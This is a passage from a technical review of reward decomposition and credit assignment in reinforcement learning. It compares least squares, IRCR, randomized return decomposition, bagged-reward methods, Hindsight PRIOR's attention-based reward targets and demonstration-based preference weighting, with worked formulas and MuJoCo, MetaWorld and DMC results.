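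Least squares and RUDDER have different aims. Suppose the true reward is 1 for opening a door with a key and 0 for everything else. With enough data, least squares gives the whole reward to opening the door, because some agents pick up the key but never open the door. RUDDER moves part of the reward to picking up the key. Least squares removes the delay in reporting a reward, but the agent still has to learn which earlier actions made the reward possible.

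### The same regression with preference labels

Bradley-Terry reward learning fits the same kind of sum. For a comparison of segments $A$ and $B$, the difference between the predicted returns is

$$\hat R(A) - \hat R(B) = \sum_x \big(n^A(x) - n^B(x)\big)\,\hat r(x).$$

This is again a sum of the unknown rewards, each weighted by a difference between counts. Least squares can compare its prediction directly with the return, which is a number, whereas the label records only a choice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore passes this sum through a logistic curve and uses the cross-entropy loss. The first method is linear regression and the second is logistic regression.

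The gradients also have the same form. Under the squared loss, every step in an episode receives the gradient $2(\hat G - G)$, where $\hat G$ is the predicted return. Under the preference loss, every step in $A$ receives $P - y$. Even an exact return therefore does not identify which step produced it.

Adding a constant to every reward changes the predicted return and therefore the squared error, so least-squares decomposition determines the zero point of the rewards, unlike comparisons of equally long segments.

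### The uniform split

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid regression altogether. Their method, Iterative Relative Credit Refinement (IRCR), gives each state-action pair the average return of the episodes that contain it:

$$\hat r(x) = \text{average of } G_i \text{ over all episodes } i \text{ that contain } x.$$

This amounts to dividing each return equally among the steps of its episode and then averaging the shares that each pair receives. If all episodes are equally long, dividing by the episode's length changes only the scale. Gangwani and colleagues call the split "non-committal" and consider it natural when nothing is known about which steps matter.

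Averaging can still distinguish steps, but less accurately than least squares. For example, an agent might complete five episodes of two steps each. In three of them, it takes a key and waves its arm, for a return of 1. In the fourth, it takes the key and waits, also for a return of 1. In the fifth, it waves and waits, for a return of 0.

| Step | Average return of its episodes | Uniform split | Least squares, negligible λ |
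|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Wave | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Least squares fits the rewards for all the steps of an episode together. The fourth episode succeeded without waving and the fifth failed with it, so only the key can explain the returns. The uniform split computes each step's reward separately, so waving gets credit for the key that usually came with it. The rewards also no longer add up to the returns, totaling 0.625 instead of 0 in the failed episode. But the key still has the highest reward, and Gangwani and colleagues argue that the relative sizes of the rewards are what matter for learning.

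IRCR recalculates the averages as the agent collects more episodes and rescales the returns so that the worst so far counts as 0 and the best as 1. In a robot task with continuous states, the same state-action pair almost never occurs twice, so IRCR has no returns to average. It instead gives every step the rescaled return of its own episode and relies on the network that estimates Q-values to smooth over similar steps.

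This crude rule works well on MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which robots learn to hop, walk and run. Gangwani and colleagues withheld all rewards until the end of each episode, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. With TD3, a standard algorithm, the average score on Hopper, a one-legged robot, was 235 with the delayed reward and 2,981 with IRCR. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, it rose from −123 to 6,844. A related algorithm that passed the delayed reward back ten steps at a time scored only 626 on Hopper.

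The averages depend on the agent's past behaviour as well as on the task. Gangwani and colleagues illustrate this with two successive choices that allow four episodes, one with a return of 3 and three with a return of 1. If all four are equally common, the better first action has an average of 2. If the best episode makes up 70% of the data, that average rises to 2.75. They warn that an agent stuck in one region might receive "deceptive" rewards that keep it there, but they did not see this in their experiments.

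### Randomized return decomposition

Least squares has a practical drawback in long tasks, because each training example requires the predicted reward of every step in an episode. Ren and colleagues' method, randomized return decomposition (RRD), instead estimates the sum from $K$ steps chosen at random from the episode's $T$ steps. If $I$ is the set of chosen steps, the estimate is

$$X = \frac{T}{K}\sum_{t\in I}\hat r_t,$$

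and the loss is the average of $(G - X)^2$ over episodes and random choices of $I$.

Every step is equally likely to be chosen, so the average of $X$ is the full predicted return $\hat G$. To see what the sampling does to the loss, write the error as $G - X = (G - \hat G) + (\hat G - X)$. When one squares this and averages over the random choices, the cross term disappears because $\hat G - X$ averages to zero. What remains is

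$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G-X)^2\big] = (G-\hat G)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The standard formula for sampling without replacement gives the variance, and the result is Theorem 1 of the RRD paper, shown here for one episode:

$$\text{RRD loss} = (G-\hat G)^2 + T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t(\hat r_t)\,\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big).$$

The first term is the ordinary least-squares loss. The second is a penalty on how much the rewards vary within the episode.

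For example, take an episode of four steps with a return of 4, and compare the rewards (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Both sum to 4, so the first term is zero for both. The even rewards have no variance and therefore no penalty. The concentrated rewards have a variance of 3, so their penalty is $16 \times 3 = 48$ at $K=1$ and $16 \times 3 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = 16$ at $K=2$. At $K=4$, the penalty is zero because the sample is the whole episode.

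One can check the second figure directly. Half of the possible pairs of steps include the first step and give an estimate of $2 \times 4 = 8$, while the other half give 0. Both estimates differ from the true return by 4, so the squared error is always 16.

RRD ranges from the uniform split at $K=1$ to full least squares at $K=T$. At $K=1$, each term of the loss is $(G - T\hat r_t)^2$, which contains a single reward. If all episodes have the same length, the best value for a pair is therefore the average of $G/T$ over the episodes that contain it.

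Ren and colleagues suggest that the method could extend to preference-based reward learning. The exact formula would not apply, because it depends on the squared error, but sampling steps from each segment would have a similar effect. The preference loss is convex in the difference between the two sums, so random noise in that difference raises the average loss by roughly $\frac{1}{2}P(1-P)$ times the variance of the noise.

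### Flat rewards as a prior

The penalty shows that the uniform split favours flat rewards before any data arrive, just as an uneven rule favours the steps it weights more heavily. Both are priors, so Verma and Metcalf are comparing two priors when they compare their method for preference labels with a uniform split.

The loss can strongly favor flat rewards even at moderate values of $K$. If a single step gets the whole return $G$, the penalty is $G^2(T/K - 1)$. With $T = 1000$ and $K = 64$, the main settings in Ren and colleagues' MuJoCo experiments, that is 14.6 times $G^2$. Setting every reward to zero gives a loss of only $G^2$, so RRD's loss is lower for predicting no reward at all than for putting the whole return on the one step that earned it. If all other rewards stay at zero, the loss is smallest when that step gets $K/T$ of the return, or 6.4%.

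In the MuJoCo tasks, however, the prior is roughly right. The true reward on Hopper is a constant for staying upright plus a reward for forward speed, minus a small penalty for large actions. No single step determines the return, and a good episode consists mostly of good steps. IRCR's rescaled rewards are also never negative, so they encourage the agent to keep the episode going. That helps a robot whose episode ends when it falls, but it would hurt an agent that should finish quickly.

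Ren and colleagues tested whether the penalty helps by training a second version of RRD that subtracts an estimate of the penalty from the loss. Over 30 runs per task, the version with the penalty learned faster and reached better policies in most MuJoCo tasks, and it generally did better than IRCR and RUDDER. The penalty might help by ruling out strange rewards that happen to fit the returns or by making the gradients less noisy, but the comparison does not show which.

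They then varied $K$ from 1 to 128. Larger values generally did better, but the gains beyond 64 were marginal in most tasks and clear only on Half-Cheetah, where episodes are longest because they never end early. Every run used 256 steps per training batch, so a larger $K$ also meant fewer episodes in each batch. The two experiments suggest that some pressure towards flat rewards helps on these tasks, but that a fully uniform split is too flat.

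There is less evidence on reward recovery. Ren and colleagues plotted the learned rewards against the distance the robot moved forward at each step and found a high correlation. These tasks mostly reward forward movement, so the method recovers at least the main pattern. They also tested four Atari games with all points withheld until the end. RRD did best in three, while IRCR did better in *Road Runner*.

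### Splitting an episode into parts

Other methods divide the return among longer stretches first. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* introduces one called Diaster. It cuts an episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network to score the two parts so that the scores add up to the return. A part's score need not be a sum of step rewards, so it can depend on the order of events.

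Diaster then scores the episode up to each step and takes the difference between successive scores, as RUDDER does with its predictions. These differences depend on the history, so a second network learns to predict them from the current state and action alone. Its output is in effect the average difference over the histories that lead to that state. Removing this second network lowered performance on all four tasks tested. The researchers attribute the drop to the rewards no longer being Markovian.

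The number of cuts connects Diaster to least squares, because cutting an episode at every step gives each step its own score. On four MuJoCo tasks, one or five cuts worked best, while cutting at every step or not at all did poorly. The poor result for cutting at every step fits with Ren and colleagues' comparison, in which least squares did worse without the penalty than with it on most tasks. With a single cut, Diaster learned faster than RRD and IRCR on most of seven tasks, although each task had only five runs.

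Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, consider an environment that itself gives rewards for parts of an episode, which they call bags. If every bag is one step long, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if one bag covers the whole episode, it is the setting of Efroni and colleagues. Bags of intermediate length resemble the segments in preference learning, except that each has a numerical reward instead of a comparison.

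The Reward Bag Transformer minimises the squared difference between each bag's reward and the sum of the predicted step rewards, and also learns to predict the next state. It computes each step's reward using attention, a weighted combination of information from other steps, earlier and later. The same action in the same state can therefore receive different rewards in different bags, so the reward is not strictly Markovian.

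Tang and colleagues tested it with bags of irregular length, some overlapping and some separated by gaps. The table gives average scores over six runs with bags of 25 to 200 steps.

| Task | Bag reward used directly | Uniform split (IRCR) | RRD | Reward Bag Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | 369 | 2,272 | 5,123 |
| Hopper | 318 | 3,353 | 2,184 | 3,500 |
| Half-Cheetah | 788 | 10,854 | 9,710 | 11,282 |
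| Walker2d | 193 | 4,145 | 3,537 | 4,983 |

The transformer scored highest on every task, but the uniform split came within 5% of it on Hopper and Half-Cheetah. The uniform split also beat RRD on three of the four tasks, whereas Ren and colleagues had usually found RRD better with whole-episode returns. Tang and colleagues had to adapt both methods to bags, so the ranking may depend partly on that adaptation. The uniform split almost failed on Ant, a four-legged robot, so it is not a safe default even for locomotion.

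In a test of reward recovery, the predicted rewards closely followed the rises and falls of the true rewards along one 1,000-step Hopper episode with bags of 100 steps, though a single episode is a small sample.

A bag's reward can also be divided by an explicit rule. *EBaReT* (2025), a system for automated bidding, trains a separate network to score each step and gives step $t$ the share

$$\frac{\exp(d_t/\beta)}{\sum_j \exp(d_j/\beta)}$$

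of its bag's reward, where $d_t$ is the step's score and the sum runs over the steps in the bag. The shares always add up to 1, so the bag's total stays the same. A large $\beta$ makes them nearly equal, and a small $\beta$ gives almost everything to the step with the highest score.

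## Hindsight PRIOR: splitting a predicted return by a world model's attention

Preference labels don't include a return to divide among the timesteps, so Verma and Metcalf divide the return that the reward model predicts. In their method, Hindsight PRIOR, a second network learns to predict the next state of the environment. Each timestep's share of the return depends on how heavily that network relies on that timestep.

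The shares are a soft constraint on the reward model, which is penalized for departing from them but can still do so. *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2022) had already proposed building assumptions about the reward into training in this way. Hindsight PRIOR takes its assumption from a world model.

### Measuring importance with a world model

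The method starts from the idea that the states and actions that best summarise a segment in hindsight are the ones that best predict what comes later. Verma and Metcalf cite psychological research suggesting that people who evaluate a behaviour attend only to the parts they need. They then assume that a person would rely on roughly the same steps as a network that predicts the future. In the drawer example, gripping the handle might be such a step, because it makes the drawer much more likely to open.

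They adapted the world model from *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) to find these steps. An encoder compresses each state into a short code, and a transformer reads the codes and actions so far and predicts the next code. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual codes, so it needs neither rewards nor preference labels.

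The original model played Atari games from images, and it also took rewards as input and predicted them. Verma and Metcalf removed the rewards, because the reward model is still changing in their setting, and replaced the images with the simulator's internal state. The encoder is trained during the agent's initial exploration and then frozen. The transformer continues to train every 2,000 steps on the agent's stored experience, so the method needs no extra interaction with the environment.

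For each prediction, an attention layer in the transformer gives every input so far a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. Hindsight PRIOR feeds a segment into the transformer one step at a time and reads off the weights at the last step, where the transformer predicts the state that follows the segment. The state and action of a timestep are separate inputs, so the method adds their weights and then averages over the $L$ layers:

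$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big(\text{attn}^{\,l}_{s_t} + \text{attn}^{\,l}_{a_t}\big).$$

For example, suppose a network has two layers. In the first layer, the step where the robot grips the handle gets weights of 0.2 for the state and 0.1 for the action. In the second, it gets 0.5 and 0.4. The step's share is then $(0.3 + 0.9)/2 = 0.6$. Each layer also has several attention heads with separate weights, which the formula leaves out. If we average over the heads too, the shares in a segment add up to 1.

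### Turning shares into reward targets

The reward model itself remains an ordinary Markovian one. It predicts a reward $\hat r_t$ for each of the segment's $T$ timesteps, and these add up to the predicted return $\hat G$. The target for each timestep is its share of that return, $\alpha_t \hat G$, and the prior loss is the mean squared difference between the rewards and their targets:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2.$$

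Training minimises the usual preference loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{prior}}$, where the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior. Here is the calculation for a segment of four steps whose learned rewards are all 1.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Attention share | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Target | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 |
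| Squared difference | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 2.72 |

The prior loss is $2.72/4 = 0.68$. To lower it, training raises the reward of the second step and lowers the other three.

If training holds the targets fixed while it adjusts the rewards, the gradient for timestep $t$ is $\frac{2}{T}(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G)$. In the example, the four gradients are 0.3, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to zero. They always do when the shares add up to 1, because the rewards and the targets then have the same sum. The prior loss therefore moves reward from one step to another within a segment, while the preference loss changes the segment's return by pushing the reward at every step equally.

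If the targets change along with the rewards during each update, the prior also pulls all rewards towards zero, because halving every reward cuts the loss to a quarter. The paper's equations don't show whether Verma and Metcalf let the targets change this way.

Hindsight PRIOR sets $\lambda$ to 1000 for MetaWorld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and to 5 for walking and running tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). The paper describes $\lambda$ as a constant that puts the preference loss and the prior loss on the same scale. For example, suppose every reward in a 50-step segment is 0.1 and the shares alternate between 0.01 and 0.03. The targets are then 0.05 and 0.15, and the prior loss is 0.0025. With $\lambda = 1000$, the prior loss contributes 2.5 to the total, compared with a preference loss of 0.69 for a model that gives each segment a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With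 $\lambda = 5$, it contributes 0.0125. The right value depends on the size of the learned rewards, because doubling the rewards makes the prior loss four times as large.

### What the formula rewards and penalises

The formula is easier to examine if one separates the average reward in the segment, $m = \hat G/T$, from each step's deviation from it, $d_t = \hat r_t - m$. The target is then $T\alpha_t m$, and the loss becomes

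$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(d_t - m\,(T\alpha_t - 1)\big)^2.$$

The term $T\alpha_t - 1$ measures how far a step's share exceeds an equal share. For the second step in the table, it is $4 \times 0.6 - 1 = 1.4$. For the steps with the most attention, the loss favours above-average rewards if $m$ is positive and below-average rewards if $m$ is negative.

Attention shares are never negative, so all targets in a segment have the same sign as its return. Suppose a robot puts a cup on a shelf (reward 3) and then knocks over a vase (reward −1), with one uneventful step before and one after. The true rewards are (0, 3, −1, 0) and the return is 2. If the shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), the targets are (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2). Knocking over the vase gets the same positive target as shelving the cup, and a reward model that had learned the true rewards exactly would have a prior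 loss of 2.04.

RUDDER's rewards can be positive or negative because they follow the rises and falls of a prediction, but attention weights don't show whether a prediction rose or fell. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) similarly requires an explanation of a network's output to identify both how much each input mattered and whether its effect was positive or negative. It criticises earlier tests of attention for checking only the first.

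When the rewards in a segment sum to zero, every target is zero, regardless of the attention shares. For example, rewards of (2, −2, 1, −1) have a prior loss of 2.5, and the prior pulls all four towards zero. So a segment with a great success and an equally great failure would get the same targets as one in which nothing happened.

The targets also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the learned reward. In the table, subtracting 1 from every reward gives rewards of 0 and a prior loss of 0. Subtracting 2 gives rewards of −1 and brings the loss back to 0.68, but the second step then has a target of −2.4, the lowest of the four. All three versions fit the preference labels equally well.

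The prior loss does depend on the constant, so it selects a zero point where the labels leave one open. For a single segment with fixed deviations $d_t$, the loss is smallest when

$$m = \frac{\sum_t d_t\,(T\alpha_t - 1)}{\sum_t (T\alpha_t - 1)^2}.$$

This is positive if the rewards tend to be higher at the steps with more attention, and negative if they tend to be lower. The prior can therefore adapt to a task whose important moments are mostly bad, such as falls, by making the average reward negative. But the same constant applies to every segment, and no constant helps if good and bad moments in the same segment attract equal attention. The true rewards in DMC lie between 0 and 1, so signs would not be a problem there if the learned rewards had the same zero point, but the preference labels don't ensure that.

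The same step can also get very different targets in different segments. If gripping the handle has a share of 0.6, its target is 2.4 in a segment with a predicted return of 4 and −2.4 in a segment with a predicted return of −4, which penalizes the grip for whatever went wrong afterwards. In the key-and-door example, by contrast, RUDDER credited the key with 0.4 in both the successful and the failed episode. Because Hindsight PRIOR trains a Markovian reward, the network can only fit a compromise between conflicting targets for the same state and action.

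### Does attention find the steps that matter?

Verma and Metcalf want to find the steps that predict the future, but their formula uses only the attention weights for predicting the state right after the segment. A grip at step 10 might determine the next 30 steps and still matter little for predicting step 51. In the simulated tasks, the agent also receives the simulator's internal state. If that state contains everything the next one depends on, the last state and action are enough for a perfect prediction. If the transformer relied only on them, the formula would assign the entire return to the last timestep, even though the segment could have ended anywhere.

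In an Atari example from Robine and colleagues, attention fell mostly on the current action and the last three states. They computed the attention weights by attention rollout, which traces attention back through the layers to the inputs. Hindsight PRIOR instead averages the weights across layers, which is less exact because, from the second layer on, each position already mixes in information from earlier timesteps.

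Verma and Metcalf examined the attention weights in a few cases. When a character in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* jumped from a platform to a rope, the transformer gave weight to the point of launch, which they consider a good summary of the jump. They report a "significant overlap" between states that matter for prediction and states that matter for the task in Atari and MetaWorld, but give no measure of it. The jump example does show that the transformer uses more than the last timestep.

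Transformers can also give large weights to inputs that contain little information, called attention sinks. According to a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of the attention heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to causal masking, the rule that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Every later position can use the first one, which makes it a convenient place for surplus attention. The world model has the same restriction because it predicts the future from the past. If it developed a sink, the first timestep of each segment would get a large share of the predicted return for no reason related to the task. The evidence on sinks comes from language and vision models, so finding out whether the world model has one would require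 checking its attention weights.

Researchers disagree more broadly about whether attention weights explain predictions at all. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) reports that the weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of an input's importance, and that randomly shuffling them often barely changes the output. Verma and Metcalf cite a reply by Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, who argued that such findings do not rule out attention as an explanation in every case. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that studies in this debate mostly used simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. The findings may not apply to a transformer with several layers, but they are a reason to test its attention weights before using them to measure importance.

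Even a perfect measure of what matters for prediction may miss what matters for reward. *StarWM* (2026) describes a world model that learns which parts of an image to attend to, partly by predicting which action the agent took. Its attention missed objects that the agent affects only indirectly, such as a ball or a pole, even though the reward depended on them. Training the model to predict reward as well substantially improved results on such tasks. StarWM's attention covers image regions and Hindsight PRIOR's covers timesteps, but both use a signal about dynamics in place of one about reward.

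Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that their method also assumes the same states are important to the world model and to "an arbitrary human", and that different people might find different states important. They leave the comparison to future work. In the appendix, they say they expect attention to mark critical events, but not to match a person's reward function.

Related evidence is mixed. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared the parts of the screen that influenced Atari-playing agents with a model of where expert players look. The average correlation was 0.17 before training and 0.32 afterward. Guo and colleagues suggest that rewards produced the change by making the relevant objects stand out, but the world model in Hindsight PRIOR trains without rewards. The study also compared attention across locations on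 the screen, not across moments in time.

Researchers could also measure human attention directly by recording eye movements while people compare video clips. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), eye movements helped predict which of two images a person would choose and how confident the person was. With video, the recordings could show which moments people look at longest, although people don't necessarily base their judgments on those moments.

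### Results on nine simulated tasks

Verma and Metcalf tested the method on six MetaWorld tasks and three DMC tasks, with five random seeds each. They added Hindsight PRIOR to PEBBLE and compared it with plain PEBBLE and three other extensions. SURF uses the reward model to label additional pairs of segments, RUNE directs exploration towards states where the reward is uncertain, and MRN uses the performance of the Q-value network when it trains the reward. Every method received the same number of labels on each task, and that number ranged from 100 to 10,000 across tasks.

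The MetaWorld score is based on success rates and the DMC score on returns. At each point in training, the researchers divided the agent's result by that of an agent trained on the true reward with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. They then averaged these ratios over all of training.

| Task | PEBBLE | Hindsight PRIOR | Gain over PEBBLE | Best of SURF, RUNE and MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
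| Window open | 0.40 | 0.55 | +0.15 | 0.45 (SURF) |
| Door open | 0.62 | 0.65 | +0.03 | 0.55 (SURF) |
| Drawer open | 0.59 | 0.68 | +0.09 | 0.59 (SURF and RUNE) |
| Sweep into | 0.51 | 0.69 | +0.18 | 0.62 (MRN) |
| Button press | 0.65 | 0.69 | +0.04 | 0.67 (RUNE) |
| Door unlock | 0.62 | 0.68 | +0.06 | 0.64 (SURF) |
| **MetaWorld average** | 0.56 | 0.66 | +0.10 | 0.56 (SURF) |
| Walker walk | 0.46 | 0.60 | +0.14 | 0.66 (SURF) |
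| Cheetah run | 0.33 | 0.51 | +0.18 | 0.46 (MRN) |
| Quadruped walk | 0.66 | 0.65 | −0.01 | 0.64 (SURF) |
| **DMC average** | 0.48 | 0.59 | +0.11 | 0.55 (SURF) |

Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on seven of the nine tasks. SURF did better on walker walk, and PEBBLE was ahead by 0.01 on quadruped walk. The gain over PEBBLE ranged from 0.03 on door open to 0.18 on cheetah run and sweep into.

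The paper's abstract reports gains of 20% on MetaWorld and 15% on DMC, which match the gains over the average of the four other methods. The gains over the best of those methods are about 18% and 7%.

The score averages over training, so it depends on how fast an agent learns as well as on its final performance. On door open, Hindsight PRIOR reached a success rate of 100% after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for the other methods, yet its score was only 0.65. The agents received new labels at regular intervals, so an agent that reached a given level of performance sooner also used fewer labels. On window open, Hindsight PRIOR also had a higher final success rate, 100% compared with 80%.

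Verma and Metcalf report that the gains over each of the other methods are statistically significant. However, their p-values correspond to eight pairs of scores on MetaWorld and nine on DMC, which is hard to reconcile with the six MetaWorld tasks and three DMC tasks in the tables. The same kind of test on the listed task scores gives a p-value of about 0.01 for the gain over PEBBLE on MetaWorld and about 0.2 on DMC. The evidence for a general benefit is therefore fairly good on MetaWorld and weak on DMC, where there are only three tasks and one shows no gain.

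The labels came from a synthetic labeller that weighs every timestep equally, so a match with human attention cannot explain the gains. The experiments evaluate only the trained policies, not how closely the learned reward matches the true one at each timestep. The paper's claim that the method "recovers" more reward means that the trained agent collects more of the true reward.

A further test on window open used a labeller that gave the wrong answer for 10%, 20% or 40% of the comparisons. Hindsight PRIOR outperformed PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20% wrong labels it did better than PEBBLE did with no wrong labels. One possible reason is that the prior loss contains no labels, so wrong answers affect it only through the predicted returns. However, the test covers only one task.

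The method also worked with segments of 200 steps instead of 50, even though each label then covers four times as many timesteps. Combining Hindsight PRIOR with SURF gave no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone.

### Changing one part of the method at a time

To find out why the method helps, Verma and Metcalf replaced its attention shares with equal ones. Then $T\alpha_t - 1$ is zero for every step, and the prior loss is the variance of the rewards within the segment, which RRD also penalises. This version performed worse than Hindsight PRIOR and about as well as PEBBLE, or slightly better on some tasks, so redistribution alone does not explain the gains.

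Another version tested whether it is enough to give the reward model some knowledge of how the environment works. It used a bisimulation loss, which trains the reward network to represent states as closer together the more similar their rewards and next states are. This version did slightly better than PEBBLE but worse than Hindsight PRIOR, so knowledge of the dynamics may account for part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain.

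The researchers also asked whether stronger differences in attention would help. They rescaled the shares so that the lowest in a segment became 0 and the highest became 1, and then applied a softmax, which exponentiates each value and divides by the sum:

$$\hat\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(u_t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}, \qquad u_t = \frac{\alpha_t - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}.$$

According to the paper, this amplifies the attention weights and moves them further from a uniform split. But since $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1, the largest new share is always $e^1/e^0 \approx 2.72$ times the smallest. The shares in the earlier example, (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), become about (0.17, 0.46, 0.21, 0.17), which is closer to uniform. In a segment of 50 steps, no step can get more than 5.3% of the return, even if its original share was 60%.

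The rescaling widens the range only if the largest original share was less than 2.72 times the smallest. It may have been, but the paper does not report the spread of the original shares. The rescaled version performed about as well as the original, and Verma and Metcalf conclude from this that there is no need to discourage uniform shares explicitly. If the original attention was already more uneven than the rescaling allows, the test instead shows that milder differences work about as well. In either case, the order of the shares may matter more than their exact sizes.

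In the last of these experiments, the researchers made $\lambda$ so large that the preference labels had almost no influence, and the agent learned nothing useful. They take this as evidence that concentrating reward on important states is not sufficient and that the targets are not specific to the task. The failure is to be expected from the formula. The prior loss is zero when the reward is zero everywhere and, within a single segment, when the rewards are any multiple of the attention shares, including a negative one, so only the labels can determine which behaviour is better.

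These comparisons show that attention shares worked better than equal shares, but not that the attention found the right steps. Shuffling the shares within each segment would test that, since it would keep them just as uneven but remove their connection to particular events. Another comparison would give larger shares to later timesteps regardless of what happened in them, in case the transformer mainly relies on recent states.

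### Later alternatives

In later work, Taranovic and colleagues object that Hindsight PRIOR must interact with the environment during training and needs substantially more data than their own method, PAWS, which learns from a fixed dataset. PAWS scores each segment as a whole instead of dividing credit among its timesteps. It then trains the policy to imitate the actions in high-scoring segments, weighting every action in a segment equally.

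In their 2025 paper on search-based credit assignment, Gao and colleagues wrote that existing preference-learning methods offered "little analysis or resolution" of the problem. They compared their method with five others but not with Hindsight PRIOR, so their results do not show which way of finding important steps works better.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites the use of transformer world models to estimate importance, but instead uses a large language model to change as few steps of the preferred segment as possible so that it would no longer be preferred. An additional loss separates the rewards of the original and edited versions at the changed steps and keeps them consistent elsewhere. Unlike an attention weight, an edit indicates that the original step should earn more reward than its replacement. The credit depends on whether the language model correctly identifies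 what made the segment better.

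## Importance weights inside the preference model

Hindsight PRIOR keeps the ordinary preference model and adds a second loss that pulls the rewards towards targets. A more direct way to divide credit unevenly is to change the sum inside the Bradley-Terry model, so that some timesteps count for more when the model scores a segment. Each timestep gets an importance weight $w_t$, and the score of segment $A$ becomes

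$$\hat R_w(A) = \sum_t w_t^A\,\hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A).$$

The model turns the difference between two such scores into the probability $P$ of preferring $A$, as before. If the weights stay fixed during training, the gradient for each reward is the ordinary one multiplied by its weight:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t^A} = w_t^A\,(P-y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r_t^B} = w_t^B\,(y-P).$$

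A step with a weight of 0.5 therefore receives ten times the gradient of a step in the same segment with a weight of 0.05. If every weight is 1, the preference model is the ordinary unweighted one.

### Weights from an expert demonstration

Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), which Gao and colleagues proposed in their 2025 paper on search-based credit assignment, takes its weights from an expert demonstration, a recording of the task done well. For each state-action pair in a labelled segment, SPW searches the demonstration for the most similar pair and measures the distance $d_t$ between the two, for example as a straight line. A softmax then turns the distances in a segment of $H$ steps into weights that add up to 1:

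$$w_t = \frac{\exp(-d_t/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{H}\exp(-d_j/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the step closest to the demonstration, and a very high one makes the weights almost equal.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the demonstration | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Weight at τ = 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
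| Weight at τ = 2 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

The weights depend only on the differences between the steps' distances from the demonstration. A segment whose steps are all equally far from it gets the same equal weights as a segment that copies it exactly, so the choice of the better segment still depends entirely on the label. The weights also measure resemblance, which is only a stand-in for importance. In the demonstration itself, every step would have a distance of zero, so the first movement of the arm would count as much as the pull that opens the drawer.

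In a rejected segment, the most expert-like step gets the largest downward push. Suppose a robot grips the handle just as the expert did and then lets go, which the expert never did. The grip is pushed down the most because it is close to the demonstration, while letting go is pushed down only a little. Correcting this requires other comparisons that include segments where the same grip led to success.

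The paper's main text does not state which reward the policy trains on, but the weights are probably not used at that stage. The softmax defines a step's weight only relative to the other steps in a labelled segment, and most of the data is outside those segments. SPW uses datasets from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), which applies the learned reward to every state-action pair in the data and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. If Gao and colleagues do the same, the policy receives an ordinary Markovian reward, and the weights affect the policy only through the training of the reward model.

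Dropping the weights creates a mismatch, however. The labels constrain a weighted average of the rewards, while the policy maximises their plain sum.

### Why unweighted rewards come out nearly flat

Gao and colleagues designed SPW after plotting the rewards that the plain model learned for a box-closing task. The learned rewards hardly varied within a segment, even though the true reward varied. They attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which "stops pushing the two trajectories apart" once the preferred segment has the higher sum, so most states end up with similar, average rewards.

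The formula for the gradient contradicts the word "stops". For a preferred segment with a lead of $D$, the push on each reward has the size

$$1-P = \frac{1}{1+e^{D}}.$$

It is 0.5 when the two sums are equal, 0.27 at a lead of 1, and 0.007 at a lead of 5. It shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent trains a linear model on data the model can classify perfectly, the leads keep growing without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates. A table of rewards fitted to comparisons is such a model if there are no ties and some set of rewards agrees with every label. Neural networks and other training algorithms behave less predictably, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the rewards is the same.

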